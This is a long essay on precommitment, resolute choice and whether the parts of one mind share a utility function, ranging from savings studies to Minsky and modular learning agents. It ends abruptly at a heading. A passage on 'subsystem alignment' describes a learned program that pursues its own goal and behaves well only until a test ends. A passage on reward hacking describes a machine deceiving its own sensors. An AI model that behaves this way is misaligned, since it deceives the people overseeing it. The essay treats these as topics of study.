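People who see a temporary state coming can prepare for it. A drinker can leave his wallet at home, resolve to stop after two glasses, or tell himself that if he gives in tonight he will give in every night. These methods differ in how much the sober and the drunk self must have in common. Without his wallet he cannot buy a drink, however much he wants one by then, but a resolution works only if he still sees some point in keeping it.

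### Binding a self that disagrees

In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz observed that people who expect to abandon a plan can either settle for one they will follow or precommit, which means removing or penalising in advance an option they expect to want later. Schelling collected everyday cases, such as putting the alarm clock out of reach of the bed. The philosopher Jon Elster took his main example from Homer. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs for release.

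Ulysses expects his preferences to change, but he doesn't expect to lose his reason. As the philosopher Bruno Verbeek explains, giving in would then be rational under the orthodox theory of rational choice, because it would satisfy his strongest preference at the time. Elster therefore advises such a person to act before the preference changes.

When Ulysses has himself tied to the mast, his earlier and later selves need not agree about anything, because the ropes would hold even if the two wanted exactly opposite things. But the later Ulysses isn't cooperating, since nothing he now wants gives him a reason to stay there. Precommitment lets people act on their long-run values without common ground by making the later self's cooperation unnecessary.

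Ulysses needs his crew's cooperation. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, since the earlier and later Ulysses both give orders as captain. One answer is that Ulysses mentioned the second order when he gave the first, and told the crew to ignore it. The crew therefore know which order he meant to stand, though this doesn't prove that the earlier Ulysses was wiser. An enraged man could do the same by telling his secretary that he will want to call and apologise tomorrow, and that she must not put the call through.

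Penalties require more agreement between a person's earlier and later selves than physical restraints such as ropes do. Schelling described a clinic in Denver where patients addicted to cocaine could write a letter confessing to their drug use, which the clinic would send if they relapsed. A doctor might address his to the board that licensed him. The letter can deter him only if he still wants to keep his licence while he craves cocaine, so his two selves must agree about the licence even though they disagree about the drug.

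### Locked savings and smoking contracts

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) tested whether people want to restrict their own future choices and whether doing so helps. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a small bank in the Philippines, then offered a randomly chosen group a new savings account. Clients set a date or a target sum and could not withdraw money until they reached it, except in an emergency. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so clients had no financial incentive to accept the restriction.

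Of the 710 clients who received the offer, 202 opened an account. Women who were impatient about money available now but patient about money six months away were 15.8 percentage points more likely than other women to open one. This suggests that some of them recognised the conflict between their present and later selves.

After a year, average savings at the bank had grown by 411 pesos more among clients who received the offer than in a control group. That was only about $8, but it equalled 81 per cent of what they had held at the start. The gains varied a good deal, since half the accounts never received a second deposit. Marketers visited another group of clients and encouraged them to save in their existing accounts. Average savings grew more among clients offered the new account than among this group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Clients who received the offer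 were, however, more likely to have increased their savings at all.

By the end of the year, 110 accounts had reached the date their owners had set, and the owners of 109 left the money in. Some may not have got round to withdrawing it, but they were free to spend it, and most could have earned nothing extra by waiting. Their later selves seem to have shared their earlier selves' goal of saving, which the lock had protected from the selves in between. Other clients may have wanted protection from their relatives instead. J-PAL (2021), a research network that studies poverty, reviewed twelve randomised evaluations of such accounts and concluded that no single product suits everyone.

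Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a harsher contract with the same bank. Smokers paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, without interest, and the bank gave everyone else's to charity. Of 781 smokers offered the contract, 83 signed. By the end, their average balance was 553 pesos, about what they would have spent on cigarettes in that time.

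The researchers also gave everyone a surprise test after twelve months, when no deposits were at stake. Smokers who had received the offer, including the great majority who declined it, were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group. Between 9 and 15 per cent of the control group had stopped smoking, depending on how you count people who weren't tested, so offering the contract raised the rate by more than a third.

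Yet 66 per cent of those who signed failed to quit and lost their money. The contract required them to deposit only the first 50 pesos ($1), so their later selves decided how much more to risk. Those who failed made 7 deposits on average, compared with 21 for those who succeeded. Larger stakes may have helped people to quit, or people who were already succeeding may have been more willing to deposit money. J-PAL adds that nobody knows how much of the effect came from the money and how much from regular visits by deposit collectors. Karlan and Zinman disclosed that Karlan ran a company offering commitment contracts online and that Zinman advised it.

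### Paying to stay sober

Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, measured what people would give up to commit themselves to staying sober. He paid 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, to visit an office and take a breath test every day for three weeks. Some earned more if they arrived sober, some received a flat payment, and the rest could choose between the two.

More than a third of the men who were given a choice preferred the sobriety scheme even when the flat payment was higher than the most they could earn by arriving sober every day. They gave up about 10 per cent of a day's income to make drinking more expensive for themselves. A man who cared only about money would not do this, nor would one who expected to be content with whatever he later chose to drink.

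The scheme raised the proportion of men who arrived sober by 13 percentage points, but it left their total drinking almost unchanged. They mostly drank later in the day, after the test. The penalty covered only the hours before the visit, so the self that wanted to drink could still do so in the evening.

Even this limited change raised the men's savings at the office by more than 50 per cent, though Schilbach found no significant change in their earnings. Some men also had a savings account that they could not draw on until the study ended. This lock increased savings by itself, but it did not increase them further for men who were already in the sobriety scheme. Perhaps both measures protected the money from the same drunken self, in which case a man who was sober when deciding whether to spend it would not need the lock.

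Schilbach suggests that making important decisions at times when people don't drink could help them even if they drink as much as before. For example, a couple could agree to discuss money only at breakfast. Their evening selves don't have to agree with this rule if no decisions are left for the evening.

### Consenting in advance to compulsory treatment

Some psychiatric patients, like Ulysses with his crew, ask others in advance to override their later wishes. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* describes a document, signed by the patient and a member of the treatment team, in which the patient consents to compulsory admission or treatment in a future crisis. The patient cannot revoke the directive in the circumstances it covers. Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van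 der Ham and colleagues, 2023).

Many people with bipolar disorder lose the ability to make decisions about treatment during an episode and regain it afterwards. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) surveyed 932 people with the condition online and asked whether it was a good idea for a person's care plan to stand even if they no longer agreed with it while ill. Seventy-seven per cent said yes, 10 per cent said no and most of the others were undecided.

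The researchers then analysed the reasons 565 of the participants gave. Of the 463 supporters in this group, 411 said that illness distorted their thinking. "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon," one wrote. Among the 65 opponents, 26 thought their judgment while ill was valid, and roughly half worried about how anyone would write such a directive or carry it out.

These figures probably overstate support among patients in general. Fewer than 6 per cent of the people on the mailing list responded, and the question began with the statement that some people thought such a directive was a good idea. But many respondents knew what compulsory treatment was like. Among those who gave reasons, 36 per cent of the supporters had been detained under mental health law, compared with 25 per cent of the opponents. An earlier analysis of the survey, *Why have I not been told about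 this?*, also found more interest in self-binding among people who had experienced compulsory treatment and among those who trusted mental health services.

The survey doesn't show what the same people would say during an episode, when the directive would override them. Deciding when a directive should take effect is also hard, because patients want treatment early, before an episode does serious harm, and they may still be able to make their own decisions then. Gergel and colleagues describe this as the main concern about such directives. Ulysses didn't have this problem, because the sorceress Circe had described the route to him and he knew when to have himself tied up.

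### Why the long-run self doesn't always win

Precommitment seems to favour whichever self looks further ahead. The comment about the drinker with a hangover, on *Towards sub-agent dynamics and conflict*, argues from this that long-term motives should tend to win in the end, because a wish for immediate fun gives the drinker no reason to protect next Saturday's party.

Many people nevertheless go on drinking for years. The comment offers two explanations. First, a desire to drink is hard to suppress completely, because it may be deeply ingrained and friends and advertisements keep reviving it. Second, the desire may not be entirely short-sighted. If a man and his friends come to think of him as someone who loves a party, then even on a Tuesday morning he has a reason to keep Saturday free for one.

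The argument depends on a difference in foresight, so it doesn't favor long-run values as such. It doesn't apply to two motives that both concern the future but have opposite aims. It also fails when a short-sighted act has lasting effects. The enraged man may not care about next week, but once he has made an unforgivable remark, his calmer self can't restore the friendship by planning.

### Treating today's choice as a precedent

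Ainslie thought that people could also resist temptation without ropes or penalties. He described a person's successive selves as in limited warfare, like states that have rival aims but share some interests. Each self controls the person only for a while but cares somewhat about what happens afterwards, so it can matter to today's self whether later selves will give in.

Suppose a person who discounts delayed rewards hyperbolically can have 50 today or 80 tomorrow. They take the 50, because waiting a day reduces the value of the 80 to 40. Now suppose the same choice will come up five times, once every two days, and the person decides about all five together.

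| When the 50 is due | Value today of the 50 | Value today of the 80, a day later |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| In 2 days | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| In 4 days | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| In 6 days | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| In 8 days | 5.6 | 8.0 |
| Total | 89.4 | 91.3 |

Today's self prefers the 50 in the first row and the 80 in all the others. Over the whole series, its gains from waiting slightly outweigh its loss today. This takes at least five choices. With four, taking the 50 each time totals 83.8 and waiting for the 80 totals 83.3. In 2001 the psychologists Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello found a similar effect in college students, who chose larger, later rewards more often when they considered a series of choices together.

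But today's self would most like to take the 50 now and have later selves wait, a combination worth 101.3. The situation resembles the two farmers' prisoner's dilemma, because each self would rather be the only one to give in. According to Ainslie, today's self is deterred because people predict their own behaviour from what they have already done. If I give in today, I will expect to give in next time, and I will then see little point in holding out.

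Today's self gains 10 at once by giving in, but would lose about 12 in the other four rows if later selves then gave in too. So it has a reason to wait only if giving in would make that loss at least 84 percentage points more likely. With ten choices instead of five, an increase of 49 points would be enough. Precedents are therefore most useful for temptations that come up often.

This also explains why people prefer strict rules to flexible ones. A drinker can easily tell whether he has broken the rule "no alcohol", but under "drink in moderation" today's self can decide that three glasses were moderate. He can also allow himself an exception for his birthday without expecting it to affect ordinary days, but he can then start counting many other days as special occasions. If he breaks a strict rule even once, he may become convinced that he can't keep it.

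Bratman objects that today's choice may be only evidence of what I will do later, not a cause of it. If I am the sort of person who will give in next week anyway, waiting today gains me nothing. Ainslie can reply that the evidence itself has effects, because next week I will remember what I did today, and the memory will affect how much I expect to gain by waiting.

Either way, today's self must care about the later rewards and want the same ones the later selves want. If a man's craving is so strong that nothing after today matters to him, every reward in the table except today's 50 is worth nothing to him, so he takes the 50. When values are reversed, precedents make restraint even less appealing. If the enraged man hopes to hurt his friend at every future dinner as well, holding back tonight would mean giving up tonight's insult and, by setting a precedent, all the later ones too.

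Kaj Sotala, who has written a series of essays on minds as collections of sub-agents, suggests a further use for rules. Some sub-agents gain influence for a time, for example when a person is frightened or aroused. Sotala thinks the sub-agents need principles they can all broadly accept, partly to stop a temporarily powerful one from doing things the others would immediately reverse.

Suppose a woman panics and cancels a flight, then rebooks it the next morning for an extra fee. Her frightened self wanted to stay home and her calm self wants to travel, but neither gains from the fee. If her frightened self could foresee the rebooking, it would have its own reason not to cancel, but it would have no such reason if she could never rebook. A principle against futile acts therefore does least to prevent irreversible acts, which are often the most harmful. To prevent those, the other selves must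 either offer the powerful self something it wants or be able to stop it.

### Keeping a resolution without being forced to

Precommitment can take a lot of money or time. Nadia wants to spend the evening writing, but she knows that by then she will prefer to watch films. She could rent a desk in a library with no internet connection, but that would require some money and a long bus ride.

| Outcome | Nadia in the morning | Nadia in the evening |
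|---|---|---|
| Writes at home | 10 | 6 |
| Rents the desk and writes there | 7 | 3 |
| Watches films at home | 2 | 8 |

If she expects to give in at home, she will rent the desk, though both selves would prefer that she write at home. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that a rational person can achieve this through resolute choice, which means adopting a plan and carrying it out because she adopted it, even though her preferences at the time would favour something else.

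As *McClennen on Resolute Choice* explains, McClennen thought a person should stick to a plan only if they can defend it both when making it and when acting on it, on the grounds that it saves resources that matter to them at both times. For Nadia, these are the rent and the bus ride. David Gauthier proposed a similar test, that carrying out the plan must leave you better off than if you had never adopted it. Without her resolution, Nadia would have spent the evening in the library, which is worth only 3 to her evening self. Writing at home is worth 6, so she should write.

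The obvious objection is that the library is no longer relevant by evening. Nadia is already at home, where she can have 6 by writing or 8 by watching films. McClennen and Gauthier can answer that someone who reasons this way will end up in the library, because her morning self will foresee it. A critic can accept that but reply that it shows only that being resolute is useful, and doesn't give Nadia a reason to choose 6 over 8 this evening. She is in the same position as a farmer whose neighbour has already saved water.

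If the library closed, the argument for resolution would fail. Without the plan Nadia would watch films, which her evening self prefers, so the plan would no longer benefit both selves. Resolute choice therefore needs more common ground than precommitment does. It requires an outcome that both selves prefer to what would happen if she didn't trust herself.

In *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory*, the philosopher Natalie Gold tries to explain how the later self could have a reason to comply. Decision theorists often model a person as a series of short-lived agents, each choosing at one moment. Earlier agents can try to influence later ones, but the model has no place for willpower. Gold adds team reasoning, a theory originally about groups, in which each member asks what the team should do and then does their part. On this account, Nadia in the evening is one member of a team made up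 of all her selves.

*Team reasoning, framing, and self-control* contrasts the question "what should I-now do?" with the question of what I, the person over time, should do. If Nadia asks the first question, she chooses the films. If she asks the second instead, and the person over time would do best by writing, she writes without needing a penalty to make her. *Guard against temptation* adds that she can then recognise that her judgment of the moment favours films and still act rationally when she writes.

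A rival theory holds that willpower is not reopening a question once you have settled it. The *Final Report Summary* for the research project behind this work, published on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, objects that people often do reopen the question. A dieter looking at a cake may go through all the arguments again, but someone who reasons as a team can do that and still refuse it.

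Team reasoning requires the later self to identify with the whole person, but the theory doesn't show that it must. A self that asks only what it should do now isn't miscalculating. People may also be least likely to ask what would be best for their lives as a whole when they are in the grip of craving or rage. If the enraged man does ask, he may conclude that his life would go better without his friend. The selves therefore need some agreement about what is good for the team, as well as a willingness to belong to it.

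### Weighing selves whose ideals conflict

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that a person whose selves disagree should decide what is good for them as a whole by taking a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. This method applies the kind of sum Harsanyi used for a society to a single life, and it faces the same difficulty of comparing units of utility, here between selves instead of between people.

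Suppose we can measure the values of the angry man's two selves on one scale. His friendship is worth 6 to him when calm and 2 when enraged, while getting even is worth 1 when calm and 9 when enraged. If the enraged self has a weight of *w* and the calm self has a weight of 1 − *w*, keeping the friend scores 6 − 4*w* and getting even scores 1 + 8*w*. Getting even scores higher only if *w* is more than 5/12. If he weights his selves by how long they last, a rage of one evening gets a weight far below 5/12.

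The calculation gives the man a good reason to bind himself before the rage, but he also has to accept the calculation during it. By then he may think that only his present self should count. If he rejects the weights, he will not choose the way Pettigrew proposes.

Agreeing on weights is even harder when the change is permanent. Derek Parfit imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of her husband as gone and of the older man as someone else. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

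Parfit thought that the nobleman's wife might reasonably feel bound by her promise to the young man, and that the older man could not release her from it. She is in the position of Ulysses's crew, except that the nobleman may never return to his old ideals. Ulysses, by contrast, will be glad of the ropes once the ship has passed the Sirens, and many psychiatric patients will want their directive again when they recover. Both of the nobleman's selves may be calm and well informed, and each may endorse his own values on reflection, so neither can dismiss the other as a temporary state.

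A weighted average of the two selves' utilities doesn't settle the matter either, because choosing the weights amounts to choosing a side. If the young man's utility rises with every acre that goes to the peasants, and the older man's falls in proportion, whichever self has more weight decides what happens to all the land. Weighting each self by the number of years he lives might favour the landowner, who could live to be eighty, while giving most weight to the self who signs the document favours the socialist.

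The two men probably agree about other things. Suppose the older man could challenge the document in court, at ruinous expense and with an even chance of success. The young man can foresee the lawsuit, though he can't be rewarded later for making concessions now. If he leaves the family house and a modest income out of the gift, the older man may prefer to accept the document and keep them. The peasants would then get most of the land without a lawsuit, and each of the nobleman's selves would have his own reason to leave the document as it is.

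## Whether the parts of one mind share a utility

The nobleman's two selves live decades apart, so neither can interrupt the other, but parts of a mind that are active at the same time have to share a body. Plato argued that the soul must have parts because people can be thirsty and still refuse to drink, and one thing can't push in opposite directions at once. IAI's *You are both one self and many selves* asks whether inner conflict shows that a person is more than one agent. Even if it does, the parts might share a utility function, agree about only some outcomes, or have nothing that counts as a preference.

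### One body and one scale of value

The simplest reason to expect the parts of one mind to agree is that they all depend on the same body. If a man dies of thirst, the part of him that wanted to finish a novel fails along with the part that wanted water. Any part with aims for the future therefore has a reason to keep him alive, which gives the parts common ground but not a shared utility function.

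A body can't walk north and south at once. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* that an agent must resolve conflicts between its needs before it acts. It could do so early, by converting every need into one measure of success, or late, by rating the possible actions separately for each need and then choosing among them.

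Many neuroscientists think that the brain values very different things on a common scale. *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes an experiment by Chib and colleagues in which activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, tracked what people would pay for money, snacks and trinkets. In *Common Sense in Choice*, Shuster and Levy (2018) had people choose between a safe option and a lottery that they either saw or heard. The researchers could use brain activity from the trials with visible lotteries to estimate how much people valued the lotteries they heard, and vice versa.

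These signals may partly reflect how much something stands out. Winning $100 is both more valuable and more striking than winning $1, while losing $100 is striking but unwanted. An experiment that offers only rewards therefore can't easily separate value from salience, as *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* points out.

Even a real common scale would not show that the parts agree. A market prices bread and coats in the same money, although buyers and sellers want opposite things. A brain could likewise compare hunger and curiosity on one scale while the systems behind them favour different actions. The scale would provide a way to convert between the parts' utilities in a weighted sum like Harsanyi's, which can combine utilities that conflict.

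In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, Walasek and Brown (2023) deny that people have a universal scale. Suppose a university is choosing between a researcher with a citation index of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10, and another with 40 and 7. If only research or only teaching matters, the choice is easy. If both matter, Walasek and Brown argue, no higher value such as "academic quality" determines whether 22 points of citation index outweigh 3 points of teaching. The selectors must choose by one value alone or count the values on which each candidate wins.

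Counting wins can lead a single person in circles. Suppose someone compares three flats.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | A | B | C |
| Location | B | C | A |
| Size | C | A | B |

Suppose flat A beats B on rent and size, B beats C on rent and location, and C beats A on location and size. A person who prefers whichever flat wins on two of the three criteria will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function can represent this cycle, and a letting agent could in principle charge the person for one move after another. Walasek and Brown reply that there is little evidence that such inconsistencies make people poorer or less happy. They think it is usually clear in daily life which value matters, as when a thirsty person chooses a sorbet over fries.

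### Subsystem alignment

An agent with conflicting parts may also waste effort. A driver who presses the accelerator and the brake together might travel at 30 miles an hour, but pressing the accelerator lightly would give the same speed with less fuel and wear. When parts of a mind cancel each other's efforts in this way, and each loses something as a result, both would gain by stopping. Evolution and learning should therefore favour minds that settle their conflicts with little waste. But the parts may still disagree about everything except avoiding waste, like two states that would both lose by fighting.

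In *Embedded Agency*, a work on AI design, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use the term "subsystem alignment" for the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working at cross purposes. They imagine an agent with two parts. One tries only to form accurate beliefs, and the other tries to achieve the agent's goal, using those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the goal-seeking part becomes much more capable than the belief-forming part, misleading the belief-forming part may be easier than achieving the goal.

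Demski and Garrabrant admit that treating the two parts as separate agents is not very realistic. The example illustrates a more general requirement they call robustness to relative scale, meaning that a design should not depend on its parts being about equally powerful.

They give three reasons why anyone would build an agent whose parts conflict:

- Subgoals: a large task may be manageable only in pieces. A system that builds houses might assign the stairs to a part that cares about nothing else, and that part might then use up the materials for the roof.
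- Pointers: a part could avoid this by caring about stairs only as parts of houses. But it needs some simple way to refer to the larger goal, since otherwise the system would need a second complete house-builder inside it. A simple reference leaves room for the part to convince the system that it is doing its job without doing it.
- Search: designers often don't know how to solve a problem, so they search through many possible programs for one that works. The program they find may itself be pursuing a goal.

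When a search finds a program with its own goal, that goal has to agree with the original one on the examples the search checks, or the search would have rejected the program, but the two goals may rank untested outcomes in opposite ways. A search for something that makes pizza may find something that enjoys kneading dough. A long record of working together is therefore weak evidence of a shared utility function. A sufficiently capable program might even recognise the test and behave well only until it ended.

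Demski and Garrabrant give evolution as a real example. It selected organisms for how well they reproduced, yet people want many other things, and some use contraception. Demski and Garrabrant advise aiming to build a unified system that doesn't work against itself. This is difficult, which suggests that not every mind is unified from the start.

### Minsky's society of mind

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky thought that ordinary minds were not unified. In *The Society of Mind*, a book from the 1980s, he described a mind as a large collection of simple processes, which he called agents. In the chapter *Conflict*, a child plays with blocks. An agent called Builder works to make a tower taller, and another, Wrecker, to knock it down. Both belong to a higher agent, Play-with-Blocks, which competes with Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals. Above them, Play competes with Eat and Sleep.

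Minsky defined the principle of noncompromise, reproduced in Nygren's *Glossary of Terms*, as the idea that a lasting conflict among an agent's subordinates lowers that agent's status among its own competitors. For example, if Builder and Wrecker stay in conflict, Play-with-Blocks weakens, and the dolls may win the child's attention. If the conflict continues, Play weakens too, and Sleep may take control.

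The principle also applies to judgments. Children often think that pouring water from a wide glass into a tall, thin one increases the amount of water. In Minsky's *Papert's Principle* (1988), one agent responds to the height of the water and reports "more", while another responds to its narrowness and reports "less". An averaging system would report "about the same". Minsky's administrator instead reports nothing when both are active, leaving the question to other agents, such as one that registers whether anyone has added water.

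Builder and Wrecker seem to have common ground, because neither can achieve its goal if the child goes to sleep. Sleep plays the same role for them as the lawsuit did for Vera and Tom. But they don't need to recognise this for the system to work. Nobody has to persuade Wrecker to wait, since the conflict ends both agents' turn. In the committee of vetoes, by contrast, a deadlock leaves things as they are.

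Minsky's *ONR Final Report 1988* argues that exploitation matters more than cooperation in a mind. The specialised parts use different internal representations, so they can't understand each other. Each learns to use some of the others for what they do without knowing how they do it, as most people use a telephone. Other parts must manage the specialists and settle their conflicts over limited resources, working only with summaries that the specialists prepare.

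### Genes from the mother and genes from the father

Every human genome may contain a conflict of interests. People inherit one copy of most genes from each parent, and usually both copies are active. According to *The contribution of imprinted genes to neurodevelopmental and neuropsychiatric disorders*, only the mother's copy or only the father's is active at about 200 known places in the genome. Biologists call this genomic imprinting.

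In Edge's *Genomic Imprinting*, the evolutionary biologist David Haig compares maximising fitness to maximising a utility function and suggests that different agents within one individual can have different fitness functions because they have different relatives. His example is a man who could give up his life to save three half-brothers, who share his mother but not his father. A gene from his mother has a one-half chance of being in each brother, so the sacrifice saves 1.5 copies on average and loses one. A gene from his father is in none of them, so the sacrifice only loses a copy.

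The same arithmetic shows where the genes' interests agree.

| The man dies to save | Net copies, gene from his mother | Net copies, gene from his father |
|---|---|---|
| Three half-brothers with the same mother | +0.5 | −1 |
| Three full brothers | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| One full brother | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The genes are only partly opposed. They benefit equally when the man stays healthy and has children, because each has the same chance of passing to a child. Haig (2014), in *Coadaptation and conflict, misconception and muddle*, complains that people overlook the cooperative side of the theory, even though the theory sets out conditions for both cooperation and conflict between mothers and offspring.

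Where the genes do conflict, natural selection need not produce a compromise. Suppose a gene makes a growth factor, and the best total amount is 100 units for the father's copy and 60 for the mother's. At first each copy makes 40, for a total of 80. Selection then favours a father's copy that makes more and a mother's copy that makes less, until the father's makes 100 and the mother's makes nothing. *Intrafamily and intragenomic conflicts in human warfare* calls this the "loudest voice prevails" principle. The outcome is stable even though the total is set entirely by what is best for the father's copy.

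The biologist Robert Trivers boldly concludes that "We literally have a paternal self and a maternal self". Imprinted genes are certainly active in the brain, and they can affect choices. Dent, Humby and colleagues (2018), in *Impulsive Choice in Mice Lacking Paternal Expression of Grb10*, found that removing the active paternal copy of one gene changed how mice chose between a smaller food reward and a delayed one.

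A gene can make a mouse more or less patient without giving it a patient self and an impatient self. The adult mouse may have a single, settled preference produced by an old conflict between genes. *Does intragenomic conflict predict intrapersonal conflict?* (2016) describes the step from genes to inner conflict as speculation. The evolutionary explanation of imprinting is also uncertain, since *Epigenetics, human imprintome, and chronic diseases* lists it as one of several theories.

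### Hands that act against each other

Surgeons occasionally treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. Afterwards, a few patients find their hands working against each other. One hand buttons a shirt while the other unbuttons it, or one opens a drawer and the other shuts it. The neurologist Andrew Akelaitis described such cases in the 1940s. Each hemisphere mainly controls the hand on the opposite side, and the left hemisphere usually controls speech, so a patient will typically disown what the left hand is doing.

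A hemisphere could undo a button without wanting the shirt off. It might be reacting to the sight of the button, or carrying out a habit that the other hemisphere would normally have suppressed. The unbuttoning therefore doesn't show that the hemispheres have opposite utility functions, or that the surgery merely stopped them from negotiating. To show a conflict of values, we would need evidence that the left hand kept trying to remove the shirt by other means, such as pulling it over the patient's head.

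The conflicts usually fade, and most patients manage everyday tasks with both hands. Their hemispheres still share a bloodstream, a stomach and the lower parts of the brain, and both can see and feel what the body does. Even if one hemisphere preferred the blue shirt and the other the white one, both could prefer wearing either to being cold. The surgery shows how much coordination depends on communication, but it is weaker evidence about whether the hemispheres ever wanted different things.

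### A learning agent with a module for each need

Dulberg and colleagues used a simulation to test whether an agent benefits from having parts with separate aims. Their agent moves around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. It has four internal levels, like the levels of water and sugar in a body. Each level starts at 0.5 and has a target of 5. It falls by 0.004 at every step and rises when the agent reaches the matching resource. The agent sees only a three-by-three patch of the grid and can't be in two places at once, so its needs compete. It learns over one continuous run of 30,000 steps.

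One version of the agent has a single neural network, which is rewarded for bringing the agent's levels closer to their targets overall. The modular version has four smaller networks, each of which receives the same information but is rewarded only for its own level. Both versions have about 1.09 million adjustable parameters in total.

Each module estimates how good every possible move is for its own need, and the agent adds up the estimates. Suppose the water module rates a step north at 3 and a step east at 1, while the food module rates them at 0 and 4. If the other modules rate both steps at 0, north totals 3 and east totals 5, so the agent goes east.

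Learning agents usually need to make random moves at first, or they may never discover anything better than what they already do. The researchers reduced the proportion of random moves from 100 per cent to 1 per cent over a period of between 1 and 10,000 steps. The single-objective agent did better with longer periods, but the modular agent did as well as or better than the best single-objective agents even with a period of only one step. When the food module prevails, it takes the agent to places that the water module would not have chosen, where there may be water.

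Halfway through another test, the researchers fixed one level at 20. The modular agent kept the other three near their targets, while the single-objective agent was badly disturbed and did not clearly recover.

The reward formulas may explain part of this difference. A module's reward is the reduction in the square of its level's distance from the target. The single-objective agent's reward is the reduction in the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of all four distances. If every level is 1 away from its target and the agent fully corrects one of them, that level's module receives a reward of 1, while the single-objective agent receives about 0.27.

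| | Single-objective agent's reward | Module's reward |
|---|---|---|
| All four levels free to change | √4 − √3 = 0.27 | 1 |
| One level stuck at 20, which is 15 too high | √50,628 − √50,627 = 0.002 | 1 |

The stuck level makes the single-objective agent's reward for meeting its other needs about 120 times smaller. A single objective that added up the squared distances would not have this problem, since correcting the level would earn 1 in both cases. So the test doesn't show that all single objectives would have done as badly.

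A later paper from the same project, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), compared the two designs in a wider range of environments. The modular agents again explored without being forced to and coped better when conditions changed. They also still did well as the number of needs grew. The paper suggests that this may be why people have often described themselves as having "multiple selves".

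Single-objective agents can handle simpler versions of the task. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), an undivided agent with two needs learned to meet both and kept exploring.

The modules in Dulberg and colleagues' agent have different utility functions, so a capable agent evidently doesn't need parts that share one. The modules don't negotiate, though, and none can veto an action. Each learns with its own aim, but the agent acts on the sum of their estimates, which puts all four needs on a common scale with equal weights, much like Harsanyi's sum.

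### Preferences as rivals for attention

Two posts from 2026, written under Richard Ngo's mentorship in MATS, a research training programme, suggest that conflict among preferences may be useful in people too. One, *Towards sub-agent dynamics and conflict*, points out that most preferences are inactive most of the time. Bob's veganism, for example, constantly affects his weekly shopping, but his wish to be a good family member has little effect on it. A preference gains power over its rivals by coming to mind often and at the right moments. It can also lose power permanently. After an unpleasant Christmas dinner, Bob might decide that his family are disappointing and care less about pleasing them.

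The other post, *Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking*, asks why people don't satisfy their goals by deceiving themselves. A machine that wanted to observe as many paperclips as possible could connect its sensors to a simulator that displayed an endless supply. People can deceive themselves in a similar way. Alice wants to be successful, but she can judge her success only by how successful she feels. A rejection would make her feel less successful, so she avoids applying to a prestigious university and chooses one that is sure to accept her. If she also wants her friend to think of her as successful, she may feel guilty about avoiding the risk and apply after all. Her conflicting goals then make her more successful in reality.

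Alice could get this benefit without any inconsistency. Suppose that, by her own sense of success, she rates the safe application at 6 and the ambitious one, to the prestigious university, at 4. By how much they would impress her friend, she rates them at 3 and 8. In the post's model, she acts on one goal or the other at random, so with equal chances she applies to the prestigious university half the time. If she added the ratings together, the totals would be 9 and 12, and she would always apply there. Her protection comes from a second measure of success that is harder to fool, which she could include in a single utility function.

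Rivalry can also encourage self-deception. The post describes a mind that assigns parts of a calculation to different sub-processes and hopes for a high answer. A sub-process that exaggerates might win more of the work and displace an honest one. One reader objected that people often deceive themselves, and that when they don't, it is because they care about what is real. The author agreed that self-deception is common, but said the puzzle was why people don't take it far enough to kill themselves.

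### What the word "agent" adds

One objection to all these cases is that calling the parts agents explains very little. We can describe Bob as having two competing sub-agents, or we can say that he cares about animals and about his family and finds it hard to satisfy both. Both descriptions predict the same guilt and donation to charity. If we add a new sub-agent whenever a person hesitates, we can also explain any behaviour, so the explanation doesn't help us predict what people will do.

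Minsky's *Glossary and Bibliography* defines an agent as any part or process of the mind that is simple enough to understand by itself. Such a part needn't have preferences, beliefs or plans. For example, the agent Builder adds blocks to a tower, but it needn't prefer a taller tower, so asking what it would accept in exchange for a shorter one would be misleading.

Calling a part an agent is more useful if the part finds new ways to reach the same end when the old way is blocked. Dulberg and colleagues' modules do this in a limited way, because each learns which moves serve its need. A gene does not do this within one lifetime, though natural selection produces new methods over many generations. A craving is harder to classify. A smoker who runs out of cigarettes may search old coats, ask a neighbour and then drive to a petrol station, but he uses the planning ability of the whole person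 to do so. We could say that the craving is an agent that uses his intelligence, or that he is one agent who badly wants a cigarette.

The argument for common ground applies only to parts that can have reasons to follow a plan. For parts that can't, the question of what they must share before they cooperate doesn't arise, but we can still ask what makes them work together.

### Opposed muscles

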